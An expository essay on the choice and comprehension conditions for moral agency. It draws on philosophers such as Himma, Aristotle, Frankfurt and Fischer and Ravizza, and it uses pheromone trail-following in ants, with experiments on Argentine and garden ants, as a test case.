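# Responsibility and comprehension as conditions of moral agency, and the case of the trail-following ant

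## What a moral agent is, and the two conditions

A moral agent is a being that can have duties and can deserve praise or blame for what it does. Ordinary adults are moral agents, but most philosophers deny that babies, dogs and ants are. The usual explanation is that a moral agent must choose its acts freely and must recognise what matters morally in its situation. Writers often state these two conditions together, partly because beings that clearly fail one usually seem to fail the other too. But they are separate abilities, and someone who denies that an ant is a moral agent may mean that it lacks either one, or that it lacks something more basic than both.

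### Agents, moral agents and moral patients

An agent is a being that does things, rather than one that things merely happen to. In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, the philosopher Kenneth Himma contrasts a tree, which does not act when it grows leaves, with a dog, which does act when it fetches a stick. The dog acts because intentional states, meaning states of mind that are about something, cause its movement. It wants the stick and sees where it fell. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, points to less demanding theories, on which goal-directed behaviour is enough, so that bacteria and simple learning programs count as agents. She thinks moral agents probably need at least this kind of agency, and that they also need a richer kind that lets them act for moral reasons.

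A moral agent is an agent that can have duties and must answer for how it meets them. Suppose a dog bites a visitor after its owner left the gate open. The dog acted, and the visitor may shout at it, but the serious complaint is against the owner, who had a duty to shut the gate. A moral agent need not be good. Blaming a murderer makes sense because the murderer is a moral agent.

A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally, regardless of what it can do. A newborn infant is the clearest case of a patient that is not a moral agent, because hurting it wrongs it but it has no duties to anyone. An adult is both. A dog is an agent and, on most views, a patient. A tree is not an agent, and most people would say it is not a patient either. So whether an ant is a moral agent does not settle whether it matters morally how people treat ants.

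The literature is less tidy than these definitions, and Semler, who calls moral agency "a slippery concept", shows how much different philosophers include in it. Vinit Haksar defines moral agents as those whom others expect to meet the demands of morality, and Gary Watson as those who can act competently in moral matters. Someone can meet the first definition but not the second, since people sometimes expect decent conduct from someone who turns out to be incapable of it. Himma and the "standard conception" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* (2026) both tie the concept to accountability, though the same entry describes Mark Rowlands's proposal that some animals are "moral subjects", which act for moral reasons without being answerable. Accountability is the sense that matters here, because people don't hold the dog accountable.

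### Causing a harm and being responsible for it

A being can cause a harm without being morally responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives two examples. A young child can bring about a bad outcome while lacking the capacities that responsibility requires. A person can also set off an explosion by flipping a switch they had no reason to think would do anything unusual.

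The child and the switch-flipper are blameless for different reasons, though. The switch-flipper has every capacity a responsible person needs but lacked one piece of information, which excuses only this act. The child cannot yet be held responsible for anything it does, so it needs no excuse.

Most of the developed theory concerns people like the switch-flipper. In his master's thesis, *Moral Agency*, Nailer (2022) complains that philosophers have written much more about when a moral agent is responsible for an act than about which beings are moral agents. He connects the two questions by arguing that if nobody is responsible for an act outside their control, then a moral agent must be able to control its acts. Any argument that applies conditions on human responsibility to animals or machines needs a similar step.

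### Himma's two conditions

Himma reports the general view that two capacities are "necessary and jointly sufficient" for moral agency. This means that a being must have both to be a moral agent, and that having both is enough. The second claim is bolder because it would count any animal or machine with both capacities as a moral agent. Himma suspects that both capacities presuppose consciousness.

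The choice condition requires the first capacity, which is to choose one's acts freely. Himma writes that this requires, at the very least, that a being be the direct cause of its own behaviour. In his example, someone injects a person, B, with a drug that causes uncontrollable anger. B lashes out but has not freely chosen to.

The second condition is comprehension, traditionally called knowing right from wrong. Himma gives the example of a person whose psychosis prevents them from understanding the moral character of what they do, so we do not punish them. He divides this capacity into four abilities, the first of which is having moral concepts.

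In the drug example, B presumably remains a moral agent throughout and will be answerable again when the drug wears off. B lacks free choice only on this occasion. To get from B to a being that is not a moral agent at all, we have to imagine a creature that has always been in the state the drug produces and always will be.

Himma also gives a fuller definition, which Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, quote in their survey of attempts to build ethics into machines. On this version a moral agent:

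1. is an agent;
2. can make free choices;
3. can deliberate about what it ought to do;
4. can understand moral rules and apply them correctly in paradigm cases.

Paradigm cases are clear cases that fix what a rule means. Anyone who grasps the rule against murder can see that it forbids setting fire to a person. Himma requires no more than that, so a moral agent can still be wrong about a harder case such as euthanasia. The third item, deliberating about what one ought to do, is harder to place. It seems to need the concept of "ought", which would put it under comprehension, and Himma links his second capacity to rationality. But deliberation is also a large part of what distinguishes choosing from merely doing, so a being that cannot deliberate may fail both conditions.

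Brey (2014) describes the traditional notion of a moral agent in almost the same terms, as a being that knows right from wrong and can choose its actions freely. Semler's own list of key capacities differs in having no separate entry for free choice. It includes action, possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding. Nailer goes further and argues that "basic" moral agency requires only the ability to have desires about other beings' mental states, not control over one's actions or knowledge of them. He tentatively dates this ability to about 18 months of age in humans.

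Much of that disagreement depends on what blame involves. Nailer uses "blame" to mean a negative attitude towards the wrongdoer, and he allows that control and knowledge may still be necessary for weightier responses. If blame includes being liable to punishment, it is much harder to deny that the two conditions are necessary.

### Aristotle's two excuses

The two conditions have a precedent in Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, written in the fourth century BC. Aristotle begins Book III by observing that people give praise and blame for voluntary acts, and pardon or even pity for involuntary ones. He then names compulsion and ignorance as the two things that make an act involuntary.

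Strictly speaking, a person is compelled when the source of the movement lies outside them and they contribute nothing, as when the wind or captors carry a man off. Someone who acts under threat does contribute. Sailors who throw their cargo overboard in a storm would not do so in calm weather, but they move their own limbs, and Aristotle calls such acts "mixed" and closer to the voluntary.

For Aristotle, ignorance excuses an act only when it is ignorance of particular facts. For example, a man may think his spear has a button on its point, or give someone a drink to save him and kill him instead. Aristotle calls such an act involuntary only if the man is pained by it afterwards. If he feels no regret, Aristotle calls it "not voluntary".

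Compulsion corresponds closely to the choice condition, but ignorance is a poor match for the comprehension condition. Himma's second condition is knowledge of right and wrong, whereas Aristotle says that ignorance of what one ought to do is no excuse, because every wicked man has it and people blame him for it.

The conflict mostly disappears once one distinguishes lacking knowledge from lacking the capacity to acquire it. Aristotle notes that lawmakers punish people for not knowing laws that they ought to know and could easily have learned, and that they double the penalty for offences committed while drunk. His reason in both cases is that the person could have avoided the ignorance, in the second case by not getting drunk. That reason does not apply to a being that could never have learned the difference between right and wrong, which is the kind of being Himma's condition excludes.

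A second mismatch matters more for animals. Aristotle says that children and the lower animals share in voluntary action but not in choice, which he defines as a desire, reached through deliberation, for something in one's own power. So a dog that bites acts voluntarily, and neither excuse applies to it. Schauber (2003) describes the resulting puzzle in *Aristotle on Animals, Agency, and Voluntariness*: if we are responsible for all voluntary acts, then children and animals are responsible for theirs, which Aristotle seems not to believe.

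Scholars have proposed several solutions. Terence Irwin limits responsibility to normal adults. Richard Sorabji thinks Aristotle could hold a dog responsible for biting. Schauber points out that these chapters contain no term that clearly means "moral responsibility", and she reads them as an account of when to express praise and blame. One can sensibly praise a puppy in the hope of improving it without thinking it morally responsible for anything. Carron, whose view is closer to Sorabji's, argues that Aristotle allows children and animals to be responsible, in a limited, momentary sense, for what they cause through their own conscious activity.

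Whichever reading is right, the two excuses alone do not exclude animals from moral agency. If anything in Aristotle excludes them, it is his notion of choice, which already involves reasoning.

### Control and knowledge in current work

Philosophers of responsibility now speak of a control condition and an epistemic condition, which concerns knowledge or awareness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), they usually treat the two as individually necessary and jointly sufficient for a person's responsibility for a particular action. Himma uses the same wording, but his conditions are for being a moral agent at all.

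The entry's running example is John, who presses a button on a gym wall and starts a treadmill while Mary is standing on it. She falls and breaks her arm. If someone had forced John's hand onto the button, the control condition would fail. If John had mistaken the button for a light switch, the epistemic condition would fail, at least at first sight. But his ignorance may be his own fault, for example because he walked past a sign warning about the treadmill, and most philosophers think such ignorance does not excuse him. Philosophers disagree about whether John must believe that his act is wrong or only that it will hurt Mary.

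The standard view is that control and knowledge are distinct conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* list some philosophers who make the epistemic, or knowledge, condition a component of control, and a more radical group who deny that there is any distinctive epistemic condition. The first position has some appeal, because John hardly controls whether Mary gets hurt if he doesn't know that the button affects her. If it is right, then a being that doesn't understand what it is doing at all also fails the control condition, and the question of which of the two abilities it lacks is less clear-cut than it seems.

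### Two senses of "responsibility"

The word "responsibility" causes trouble here. It can mean having caused something, and it can mean a duty, as when someone says a government has a responsibility to help an ally. Those two senses are easy to spot. The troublesome pair is responsibility as free choice, which is one of the conditions, and responsibility as answerability, which is the status the conditions are supposed to secure. Consider this argument:

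1. A moral agent must be responsible.
2. An ant is not responsible.
3. So an ant is not a moral agent.

If "responsible" means "answerable", line 1 repeats the definition of a moral agent and line 2 assumes the conclusion, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has no reason to accept line 2. If "responsible" means "able to choose freely", line 2 is a claim about ants that observation could help test. The conclusion does not follow if the word has the first meaning in line 1 and the second in line 2, though the argument looks strong when read that way because line 1 is then obviously true and there might be evidence for line 2.

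Lists of criteria can lead to the same mistake. In their survey, Tolmeijer and colleagues report that John Sullins requires a robotic moral agent to have autonomy, intentionality and responsibility, and they explain responsibility as the things for which people are accountable. Read that way, the responsibility criterion cannot help anyone decide whether a robot is accountable. According to the same survey, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders distinguish the two terms. They propose that an agent is accountable for any morally assessable thing it is the source of, but responsible only if it also has the right intentional states. Himma treats the terms as equivalent, so a program could be accountable in Floridi and Sanders's sense but not in his.

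A subtler version of the circle defines free choice as whatever kind of control blame requires. This does no harm in the treadmill case, where the subject is knowledge and everyone takes John's freedom for granted. But the definition is useless for animals, because we would have to know whether an animal is open to blame before we could know whether it chooses freely. The choice condition needs content that we can check without first settling the question of blame, such as whether the creature can hold back from what it is inclined to do.

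### The ant as a test case

An ant following a pheromone trail (a line of chemical laid down by other ants of its species) is a useful test case. The ant senses the chemical, follows it to food and carries some home, which benefits the colony. A person who brought food home to hungry relatives might deserve some moral credit. Hardly anyone would give the ant such credit, but it is hard to say why. Perhaps the ant has no state of mind about food or nestmates, and so is not an agent even in Himma's basic sense. Perhaps it acts but has no choice about following the trail. Or perhaps it would deserve no credit however much choice it had, because it does not understand that others need to eat. Any one of these would justify denying the ant credit, so we have to examine its behavior to find out which is true.

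## How an ant follows a pheromone trail

An ant that finds food usually lays the trail on its way home. A black garden ant (*Lasius niger*) visibly stops for a fraction of a second, curves its abdomen down to the ground, deposits pheromone and walks on. In *Decision making in ant foragers (Lasius niger) facing conflicting private and social information*, Grüter, Czaczkes and Ratnieks (2010) counted about three deposits each time an ant crossed a short strip of paper. Other ants follow the deposits to the food and add their own on the way back, so a trail that leads to food gets stronger.

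Species differ in when they mark the ground. The Argentine ant, *Linepithema humile* (formerly *Iridomyrmex humilis*), does so even when it is exploring and has found nothing. Aron and Pasteels (1989), in *Spatial organisation in the Argentine ant Iridomyrmex humilis Mayr*, report that it leaves marks both on the way out and on the way back to the nest, and that those on the way back are longer and more frequent.

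The pheromone also evaporates, so a trail fades once ants stop renewing it. *Individual rules for trail pattern formation in Argentine ants (Linepithema humile)* (Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues, 2012) cites earlier work that gives a half-life of about 30 minutes for a synthetic version of the Argentine ant's pheromone and about four hours for extracts from the ants' bodies.

### Steering with two antennae

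An ant stays on the trail by comparing the scent at its two antennae and turning towards the stronger side. Biologists call this osmotropotaxis. Calenbuhr and Deneubourg's *Modelling trail following behaviour in ants* describes it as one of the main mechanisms of trail-following in ants and termites.

Perna and colleagues worked out how sharply Argentine ants turn. They let 12 groups of 1,000 hungry workers explore an empty circular arena, a metre across, for an hour each. They had no way to see the pheromone, so they estimated it from how many ants had already walked over each spot. Then they compared these estimates with about 600,000 short stretches of movement. On average, an ant's turn to the left fitted a simple formula:

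turn = A × (L − R) / (L + R)

Here L and R are the amounts of pheromone within a centimetre of the ant, ahead of it on the left and on the right. A is the average turn when all the pheromone is on one side, which was about 35 degrees. With 30 units on the left and 10 on the right, the ant turns left by about 17 degrees on average. With 3 units and 1 unit it turns just as far, because the turn depends only on the ratio of L to R. Evaporation weakens both sides in proportion, so the ant can keep steering along a fading trail until the scent is too faint to detect.

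The rule requires very little of the ant. Perna and colleagues found no sign that ants add up what they have smelled over time before turning. But the rule holds only on average. Individual turns varied around the prediction by about 35 degrees, as much as the largest average turn, so the rule poorly predicts what a particular ant will do next.

### The double bridge

The best-known experiments on trails are about whole colonies. In 1989 and 1990, Jean-Louis Deneubourg, Simon Goss and their collaborators published studies in which Argentine ants had to cross a bridge with two branches to reach food. When the branches were equally long, the ants used both in similar numbers at first, but the colony eventually settled on one.

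The researchers modelled each ant's choice with this function:

P(left) = (k + L)^n / [(k + L)^n + (k + R)^n]

L and R now stand for the number of ants that have already taken each branch, in place of the amount of pheromone on it. The constant k sets how many ants must pass before the trail has much effect, and n sets how strongly ants favour the better-marked branch. According to Perna and colleagues, an n of about 2 fits the bridge results best, while a corridor experiment gave 4.

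If k is 20, n is 2, and 30 ants have gone left and 10 have gone right, the probability that the next ant goes left is 50² / (50² + 30²), or 2,500 / 3,400, about 0.74.

A lead this small is not yet secure. The left branch has had 75% of the traffic but attracts slightly less than 75% of the next ants, so its share will tend to fall. At 60 ants to 20 its share is still 75%, but the probability that the next ant goes left is now 0.80, so its share will tend to grow. With n = 2, this growth begins once L × R exceeds k², which is 400 here. Until then, the other branch can easily take the lead by chance. If n were 1, the probability at 60 to 20 would be only 0.67, and the colony would go on using both branches.

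When one branch is shorter, the same process usually leads the ants to take it. Bonabeau, Theraulaz and colleagues explain in a 1997 review of self-organisation in social insects that the first ants to get back to the nest are those that took the short branch both ways. They have marked it twice while ants on the long branch are still walking, so the next ants to leave the nest find more pheromone on the short side. No ant has to try both branches and compare them. Goss, Aron and Deneubourg (1989), in *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*, called the result "self-organized", meaning that it arises from many local interactions with nothing directing the whole.

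The process can also lock a colony into the longer branch. If experimenters add the short branch later, the colony doesn't switch to it, because the long one already has too much pheromone. Garden ants are better at avoiding this, according to Bonabeau and colleagues, because an ant halfway along the long branch is often heading almost at right angles to its goal and tends to turn back. To do that, it must remember the direction of the nest or the food, which the trail doesn't indicate.

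Garden-ant colonies can also limit the build-up of a trail. *Lasius niger* foragers deposit pheromone less often when they meet nestmates on the trail or at the food, according to *Ant Lasius niger joining one-way trails go against the flow*. Grüter, Schürch and colleagues (2012) found in *Negative Feedback Enables Fast and Flexible Collective Decision-Making in Ants* that similar checks let colonies move their foragers to better food even when a strong trail leads elsewhere.

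### What the choice function leaves open

The choice function describes colonies well, but it is weaker evidence about individual ants. von Thienen, Metzler and Witte (2015), in *Modeling shortest path selection of the ant Linepithema humile using psychophysical theory*, point out that modellers had never measured its constants on ants, but had adjusted them until the function matched colonies' behaviour on the bridge. When von Thienen and his co-authors put measured responses into simulations, they had to replace the function with a different curve to explain the choice of the shorter path satisfactorily.

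Perna and colleagues have a further reason for caution. Their turning rule is proportional, like a choice function with n = 1, yet colonies behave as if n were about 2. They trace the difference to the ants' unsteady walking. Suppose an ant drifts towards the stronger side of the path as it nears a fork, and also wobbles at random. The place where it meets the fork then follows a bell curve centred a little towards the stronger side. Because most of a bell curve lies near its middle, a small shift puts a lot more of it on one side of the fork. In its simplest form, their formula is:

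P(left) = ½ × [1 + erf((L − R) / (L + R))]

The error function, erf, is a standard way to calculate areas under a bell curve. For 30 units against 10, the formula gives about 0.76, close to the 0.74 from the other function. The match depends partly on the constants chosen, but it shows that a colony can strongly prefer one branch even if each ant responds only in proportion to what it smells. The rule each ant follows may therefore be simpler than the double bridge experiment suggests.

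### The circular mill

In 1944 the American psychologist Theodore Schneirla described a case in which following the trail killed the ants. Army ants are nearly blind and depend heavily on scent and touch. If a group loses contact with its column and its leaders run into the trail of the ants behind them, the group begins to walk in a circle, which biologists call a circular mill. Each lap adds pheromone to the trail, and the ants may keep circling until they die.

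An ant in the mill steers just as it would on a good trail, but the trail no longer leads anywhere. Pheromone is a proxy for food or home, meaning a signal that usually accompanies some important fact but can occur without it. An ant with no other source of information cannot detect when a trail leads to neither food nor home.

Most ants have sources of information besides the scent. They need them even on an ordinary trail, because an ant can't tell from the scent which way is home. *Combining social and private information* (Freas, Buehlmann and Spetch, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers rotated a piece of trail 180 degrees under homebound leaf-cutting ants. The ants kept walking in the direction that matched the visual cues around them, although on the rotated trail this was the way out. Some species can also tell direction from the angles at which trails branch, but an ant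 still has to register whether it is going out or coming back.

### When memory and the trail disagree

Grüter, Czaczkes and Ratnieks tested whether an ant would depart from a trail. They placed sugar solution at the end of one arm of a T-shaped track, so that garden ants could learn which way to turn. They marked each visiting ant with dots of paint. Before testing an ant's memory, they covered the arms with fresh paper to remove any scent. To test the pheromone alone, they gave ants that had not yet found the food a choice between an arm with pheromone and one without.

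The main experiment set an ant's memory of where it had found food against a pheromone trail. When each of the 176 ants, from seven colonies, returned, the side where it had found food was unmarked and the other side had a pheromone trail.

| What the ant had to go on | Result |
|---|---|
| Memory of one visit, no trail | 74.6% chose the remembered side |
| Memory of three visits, no trail | 95.3% chose the remembered side |
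| Trail from one ant passage, no memory | 61.6% chose the marked side |
| Trail from 20 ant passages, no memory | 70.2% chose the marked side |
| Memory of one visit, trail on the other side | 84.4% chose the remembered side |
| Memory of three visits, trail on the other side | 96.5% chose the remembered side |

Even ants with no memory to guide them often ignored the trail, and nearly a third did so when it was strong. Ants with a memory mostly followed the memory, and a stronger trail made no detectable difference. To check whether ants were learning the location from nestmates inside the nest, the researchers repeated one version of the test with a single forager at a time, and 19 of 21 ants still chose the remembered side.

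So a garden ant does not have to follow every trail it meets. But this does not show that the ants deliberate, because a fixed rule such as "use memory if there is one, and otherwise use scent" would produce much the same results. Grüter and colleagues also found that the conflict between memory and scent did not slow the ants down. The median time to reach the correct side was 5.9 seconds with a strong trail on the other side and 5.7 seconds without one. Weighing up the two options might have taken the ants longer, so the lack of a delay is evidence against deliberation, but only weak evidence.

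Later experiments suggest that any such rule would need to be more complicated. Freas and colleagues describe work in which more ants followed the trail when researchers dimmed the lights, making visual memory less reliable. Ants also relied more on the trail when they had evidence that it led to good food, such as a small drop of sugar on the trail or contact with a nestmate that had fed on a rich solution. *The multi-dimensional nature of information drives prioritization of private over social information in ants* reports that extra information about food quality caused ants to switch from following their memory to following the trail, with 75% choosing the trail.

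The balance between trail and memory also varies between species. In Argentine ants, a stronger trail does lead more of the experienced foragers to follow it instead of their memory. A young Argentine ant is therefore a better philosophical example of an ant bound to its trail than an experienced garden ant.

### Passing up the nearer food

Wendt and Czaczkes (2017), in *Individual ant workers show self-control*, asked whether a garden ant can pass up food right in front of it. Many studies of self-control in animals offer a choice between a small reward now and a larger one later, but an animal may do badly at this because it doesn't understand the task. Wendt and Czaczkes used distance instead of delay, which is closer to what a foraging ant normally deals with, and offered individual workers poor food near the nest and better food further away.

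In that test, 69% of the ants went past the poor food to reach the better food. They may have just been fixated on a feeder they already knew, so Wendt and Czaczkes also ran a version in which both feeders had food of the same quality, and 83% of the ants chose the nearer one. Distance evidently mattered to the ants, and most accepted the longer walk only when it led to better food.

"Self-control" here means only giving up an immediate reward for a better one further on, as most ants in the experiment did. In people, the word often also suggests noticing a temptation and resisting it for a reason. The ants could do this without any inner struggle if the memory of better food affected their behavior more strongly than the food in front of them. Still, an animal that always took the first food it met could not pass up a reward in this way.

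### What ants can learn about a trail

Freas and colleagues describe a recent experiment in which Wenig and colleagues tested whether garden ants can change how they respond to the pheromone itself. One arm of a Y-shaped maze led to sugar and the other to a punishment (bitter quinine, an electric shock or both). The punished side varied at random, so the ants could not rely on remembering a location. When the punished arm had a pheromone trail, the ants' preference for that arm gradually fell to chance, which means they had learned to ignore the trail but not to avoid it.

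Garden ants can learn avoidance from smells. In a control experiment with an odour that was not a pheromone, they learned to stay away from the punished arm. Freas and colleagues suggest that trail pheromone has marked good routes for so much of the ants' evolutionary history that ants may be unable to treat it as a warning. Experience can weaken an ant's tendency to follow the trail, but apparently it can't turn that tendency into avoidance. If so, the ant's flexibility is limited in the way the example of the trail-following ant requires.

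Experience also affects how ants lay trails. In studies that Freas and colleagues cite, ants that took a wrong turn and then found the food deposited more pheromone than usual, while outbound ants that were about to take a wrong turn deposited less. Freas and colleagues infer that ants have some internal measure of how uncertain their information is. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. A simpler process might link hesitant walking to fewer deposits.

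Longhorn crazy ants show a different kind of flexibility when they carry something too large for one ant. Helpers lay short stretches of trail towards the nest to guide the carriers. When researchers put up a barrier with a gap wide enough for an ant but not for the load, the carriers left the trail, moved sideways along the barrier and eventually got round it. Freas and colleagues think the carriers must use something besides scent, perhaps the feel of the stuck load and a memory of their recent movements.

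### The idealised ant

The ant in the philosophical example has one sense and one rule. It is a sensing-and-following system, meaning that it detects a signal and responds by a fixed or nearly fixed rule, without representing why the response is called for. Perna and colleagues simulated ants of roughly this kind, with the measured turning rule and no memory. The simulated ants formed trails, but the trails were more winding than real ones and had more loops. The researchers concluded that the response to a single pheromone does not fully explain real trails, even in a species that relies mainly on chemical signals.

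An idealised ant is a suitable example for asking whether a system that only senses and follows a trail could be a moral agent, but the answer would not settle whether real ants are moral agents. Someone who says that a real ant is not a moral agent because it can only follow the trail needs a better reason, since real ants can do more than that. In *Are ants not only 'social insects', but also 'nomic insects'?*, Lorini, Grasso and Loi (2024) cite ants' capacities for learning and self-control and say that ants are "not mere stimuli-response machines".

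These capacities do much more to help the ant meet the choice condition than the comprehension condition. A garden ant can remember where the sugar was, abandon a trail that leads elsewhere, and walk past poor food to reach better food, all without understanding that its nestmates need to eat.

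## Free choice: what kind of control a moral agent needs

Whether an ant has any choice about following a trail depends on what free choice requires. Accounts range from requiring only that a being move itself to requiring that it be able to stand back from its motives and decide whether to act on them. The idealised ant, which has one sense and one steering rule, fails to meet most of these requirements, but an experienced garden ant, which also uses its memory, meets more of them.

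### Moving oneself

Himma requires at minimum that a being directly cause its own behaviour. An ant does something when it walks along the trail, but not when the wind blows it along. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made a similar point about spiders. A spider moves its legs when it scuttles across the floor, but when a boy pulls them, it is the boy who moves them. Frankfurt concluded that the difference between acting and being moved can't depend on abilities that only people have.

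In *Ant-I-Intellectualism*, Setiya thinks the contrast between moving oneself and being moved is real but not very informative. The same contrast exists between a patient's leg kicking when a doctor taps the knee and the leg being lifted by the doctor. But the patient doesn't choose to kick. So an ant could move itself, as the spider does, and still have no more choice about following the trail than the patient has about kicking.

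Himma's example of the drug that causes uncontrollable anger also calls for a stronger account of free choice. When B lashes out, B's own nervous system moves B's arms, much as the spider moves its legs. If B still doesn't choose freely, then some causes inside a being undermine its freedom, and we need to know which ones.

Setiya describes a possibility between a reflex and an act done for a reason. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that people who act intentionally know what they are doing without having to observe themselves. Setiya sees little reason to deny that ants know some of what they are doing, if they know anything at all. But an ant might know that it is moving a grain of sand without knowing that it does so because the pheromone points that way. Such an ant's action would be more than a reflex, but the ant couldn't compare one reason for acting with another.

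### Being able to do otherwise

A choice seems to require alternatives. Garden ants appear to have some, since even ants with no memory of the food often ignore a trail. But this is weak evidence of choice, because a random process could produce the same behavior. If something like a coin toss in an ant's nervous system sends it left, the ant could have gone right, but it had no control over which way it went.

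Frankfurt argued in 1969 that responsibility doesn't require being able to act otherwise. Suppose Ann decides to steal a bicycle. Without her knowledge, a surgeon has put a device in her brain that will make her steal it if she begins to waver. She doesn't waver, so the device never switches on. Ann could not have avoided stealing the bicycle, but she seems as blameworthy as any other thief.

Some philosophers reply that Ann did have an alternative, since she could have begun to waver. That is true, but this alternative seems too small to explain why we blame her. We seem to blame her because her own decision led her to steal the bicycle and the device did nothing. If this is right, we have to look at the process that makes the ant take one path, rather than count the paths open to it, to settle whether it chooses.

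### Determinism applies to people too

Determinism can't by itself explain why people are moral agents and ants aren't. It is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. If it is true, the argument that the ant didn't choose its turn because the scent and the state of its nervous system fixed it also applies to the person watching the ant. If it is false, the argument loses its support in both cases.

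Incompatibilists believe that nobody could choose freely in a deterministic world. Some of them, called libertarians, think that people do choose freely and that determinism is therefore false. Others, such as Derk Pereboom, doubt that anyone has the kind of free will that would make people deserve blame. On Pereboom's view, both humans and the ant lack this kind of free will.

A libertarian can say that people have free will and ants don't, but has to explain the difference. Undetermined events in human brains aren't enough to explain it, because ants' brains might have them too. An ant that wobbled off the trail because of an undetermined event wouldn't have chosen to leave it. The libertarian could answer that an undetermined event is a choice only when it settles a conflict between reasons the agent is considering. That is a good answer, but it makes the ability to consider reasons the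 difference between people and ants, and someone who accepts determinism can say that too.

Compatibilists believe that free choice could exist in a deterministic world, so they ask which processes amount to control. According to Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021), in *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, the most popular current answer is that people act freely when they can recognise reasons and act on them. They add that hardly anyone doubts that people could do this in a deterministic world. Even Pereboom accepts it, though he thinks it isn't enough for responsibility. For this kind of compatibilist, the trouble with the ant's steering rule is that it leaves out so many reasons, and adding a random element would make no difference.

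### Endorsing one's own desires

In 1971 Frankfurt proposed that free will depends on how a person's desires relate to each other. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire about your own desires. The important kind is a second-order volition, which is wanting a particular desire to move you to act. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants that desire not to move him to act. When he takes the drug anyway, his will is not free, because it isn't the will he wants.

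Frankfurt calls a being with no second-order volitions a wanton. A wanton can be very good at getting what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires it acts on. The idealised ant is at most a wanton, and may not have desires at all. The garden ant that walks past poor food to reach better food is also at most a wanton on this account. A dieter who walks past a cake shop may be glad not to have acted on the desire for cake, but nothing in the experiment suggests that the ant prefers one of its motives to the other.

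Cases of what Nomy Arpaly calls inadvertent virtue are a problem for this account. *In Praise of Animals*, by Borchert and Dewey, uses her example of Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to turn in Jim, a man escaping from slavery, but can't bring himself to do it. Huck thinks his failure is moral weakness. He acts on a motive he disapproves of, just as the addict does, but he seems to deserve praise. Nailer also denies that basic moral agency requires a being to endorse its own actions.

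Huck's case is good evidence that someone can deserve praise without endorsing the motive they act on. It is much weaker evidence about ants. Huck has opinions about his motives, though mistaken ones, so his case doesn't show that a being with no attitude to its motives could also deserve praise.

### Changing the reasons

The best-developed compatibilist account is that of Fischer and Ravizza (2012), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of a book that first appeared in 1998. They call the control that responsibility requires "guidance control". A person has it when an act comes from a mechanism that is the person's own and that responds to reasons. "Mechanism" here means the process that leads to the act, such as deliberation or habit. The test for responding to reasons works like this:

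1. Identify the kind of mechanism that actually produced the act.
2. Keep that kind of mechanism, but imagine situations in which there is a sufficient reason to do something else.
3. Ask whether the agent would recognise the reason. This is receptivity.
4. Ask whether the agent would then act on it. This is reactivity.

In the drug example, B lacks the control a moral agent needs because the rage would continue whatever reasons there were to stop. B can normally respond to reasons, but as Fischer told 3:AM, the behaviour must actually come from that capacity.

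The test also has to specify how many reasons the mechanism must respond to. If it had to respond to all of them, nobody would be responsible for acting from weakness of will. If one were enough, the test would be too easy to pass. A shoplifter who would put a coat back if one guard were watching, but not if two were, would pass it. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* reports that Fischer and Ravizza call this the "problem of strange patterns". Their solution requires more receptivity than reactivity. The agent must recognise reasons in a pattern that others can understand, but needs to act on a sufficient reason in only one imagined situation, because they think a mechanism that can react to one such reason can react to others.

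That last step is doubtful. Alfred Mele's counterexample is a man with agoraphobia who would leave his house only if it were on fire. He passes the test, but it seems unfair to blame him for staying at home on an ordinary day.

### The ant and the exhausted food

Suppose the idealised ant is on a trail to sugar that other ants finished an hour ago. The mechanism is the steering rule. The absence of sugar is a good reason to go elsewhere, but the rule responds only to scent. The ant keeps following the trail, so it fails the test at the third step.

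Evaporation doesn't help much, because the ant can follow a fading trail until the scent is almost gone. The colony does respond to the loss of the food, since the trail fades once ants stop renewing it, but the response is slow and doesn't require any ant on the trail to know that the food is gone.

An experienced garden ant is harder to judge. If its mechanism is following scent, the ant fails for the same reason. But the mechanism may be the whole system that combines memory, scent and taste when the ant picks a route. Most garden ants passed up nearby food only when there was better food further on, a pattern an observer can easily understand. So if the mechanism is the whole system, the ant responds to at least some facts that count as reasons for it to go one way or the other.

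So the verdict depends on how broadly we describe the mechanism, and the four steps don't specify how broad the description should be. The broader description seems fairer to the garden ant, because its memory can override the scent at the same junction. The idealised ant has no other process that a broader description could include.

### The ant and the trapped nestmate

Suppose a nestmate lies trapped under a pebble beside the trail. A person walking home with the shopping would have a strong reason to stop and help someone in that position. The idealised ant walks past, because it responds only to the amounts of pheromone, and those have not changed.

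The foraging experiments are no evidence that a garden ant would do any better. Researchers varied the food, the distance, the light and the scent, but not whether another ant needed help. Some ants do rescue trapped relatives, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions. But if a separate mechanism produces these rescues, they can't count in favour of trail-following, because the test holds the trail-following mechanism fixed.

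An ant may respond quite well to facts about food without responding to any moral reasons. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller include moral reasons among those a responsible agent must be able to respond to. If control requires this ability, the ant lacks control. But the ant lacks the ability because it doesn't register that its nestmate needs help, which sounds more like a failure of comprehension than of control.

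Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller accept the overlap, since they regard the knowledge condition as an aspect of control. They also set a low standard for detecting a morally relevant feature. They point out that we have no special sense for people in need, and that we notice someone is drowning because the person yells and waves. On their account, detection requires only an internal state whose presence changes the probability that the feature is there. By that standard, an ant that smells a trail detects food. But they allow that recognising a reason might also require the agent to be aware of what it detects as a reason to act.

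To keep the choice condition separate from the comprehension condition, we should first ask whether a being's behaviour responds to any reasons, and then whether any of those reasons are moral. The experienced garden ant's behaviour responds to reasons to some extent. The fact that it ignores a trapped nestmate is relevant to the second question, but doesn't show that it lacks control.

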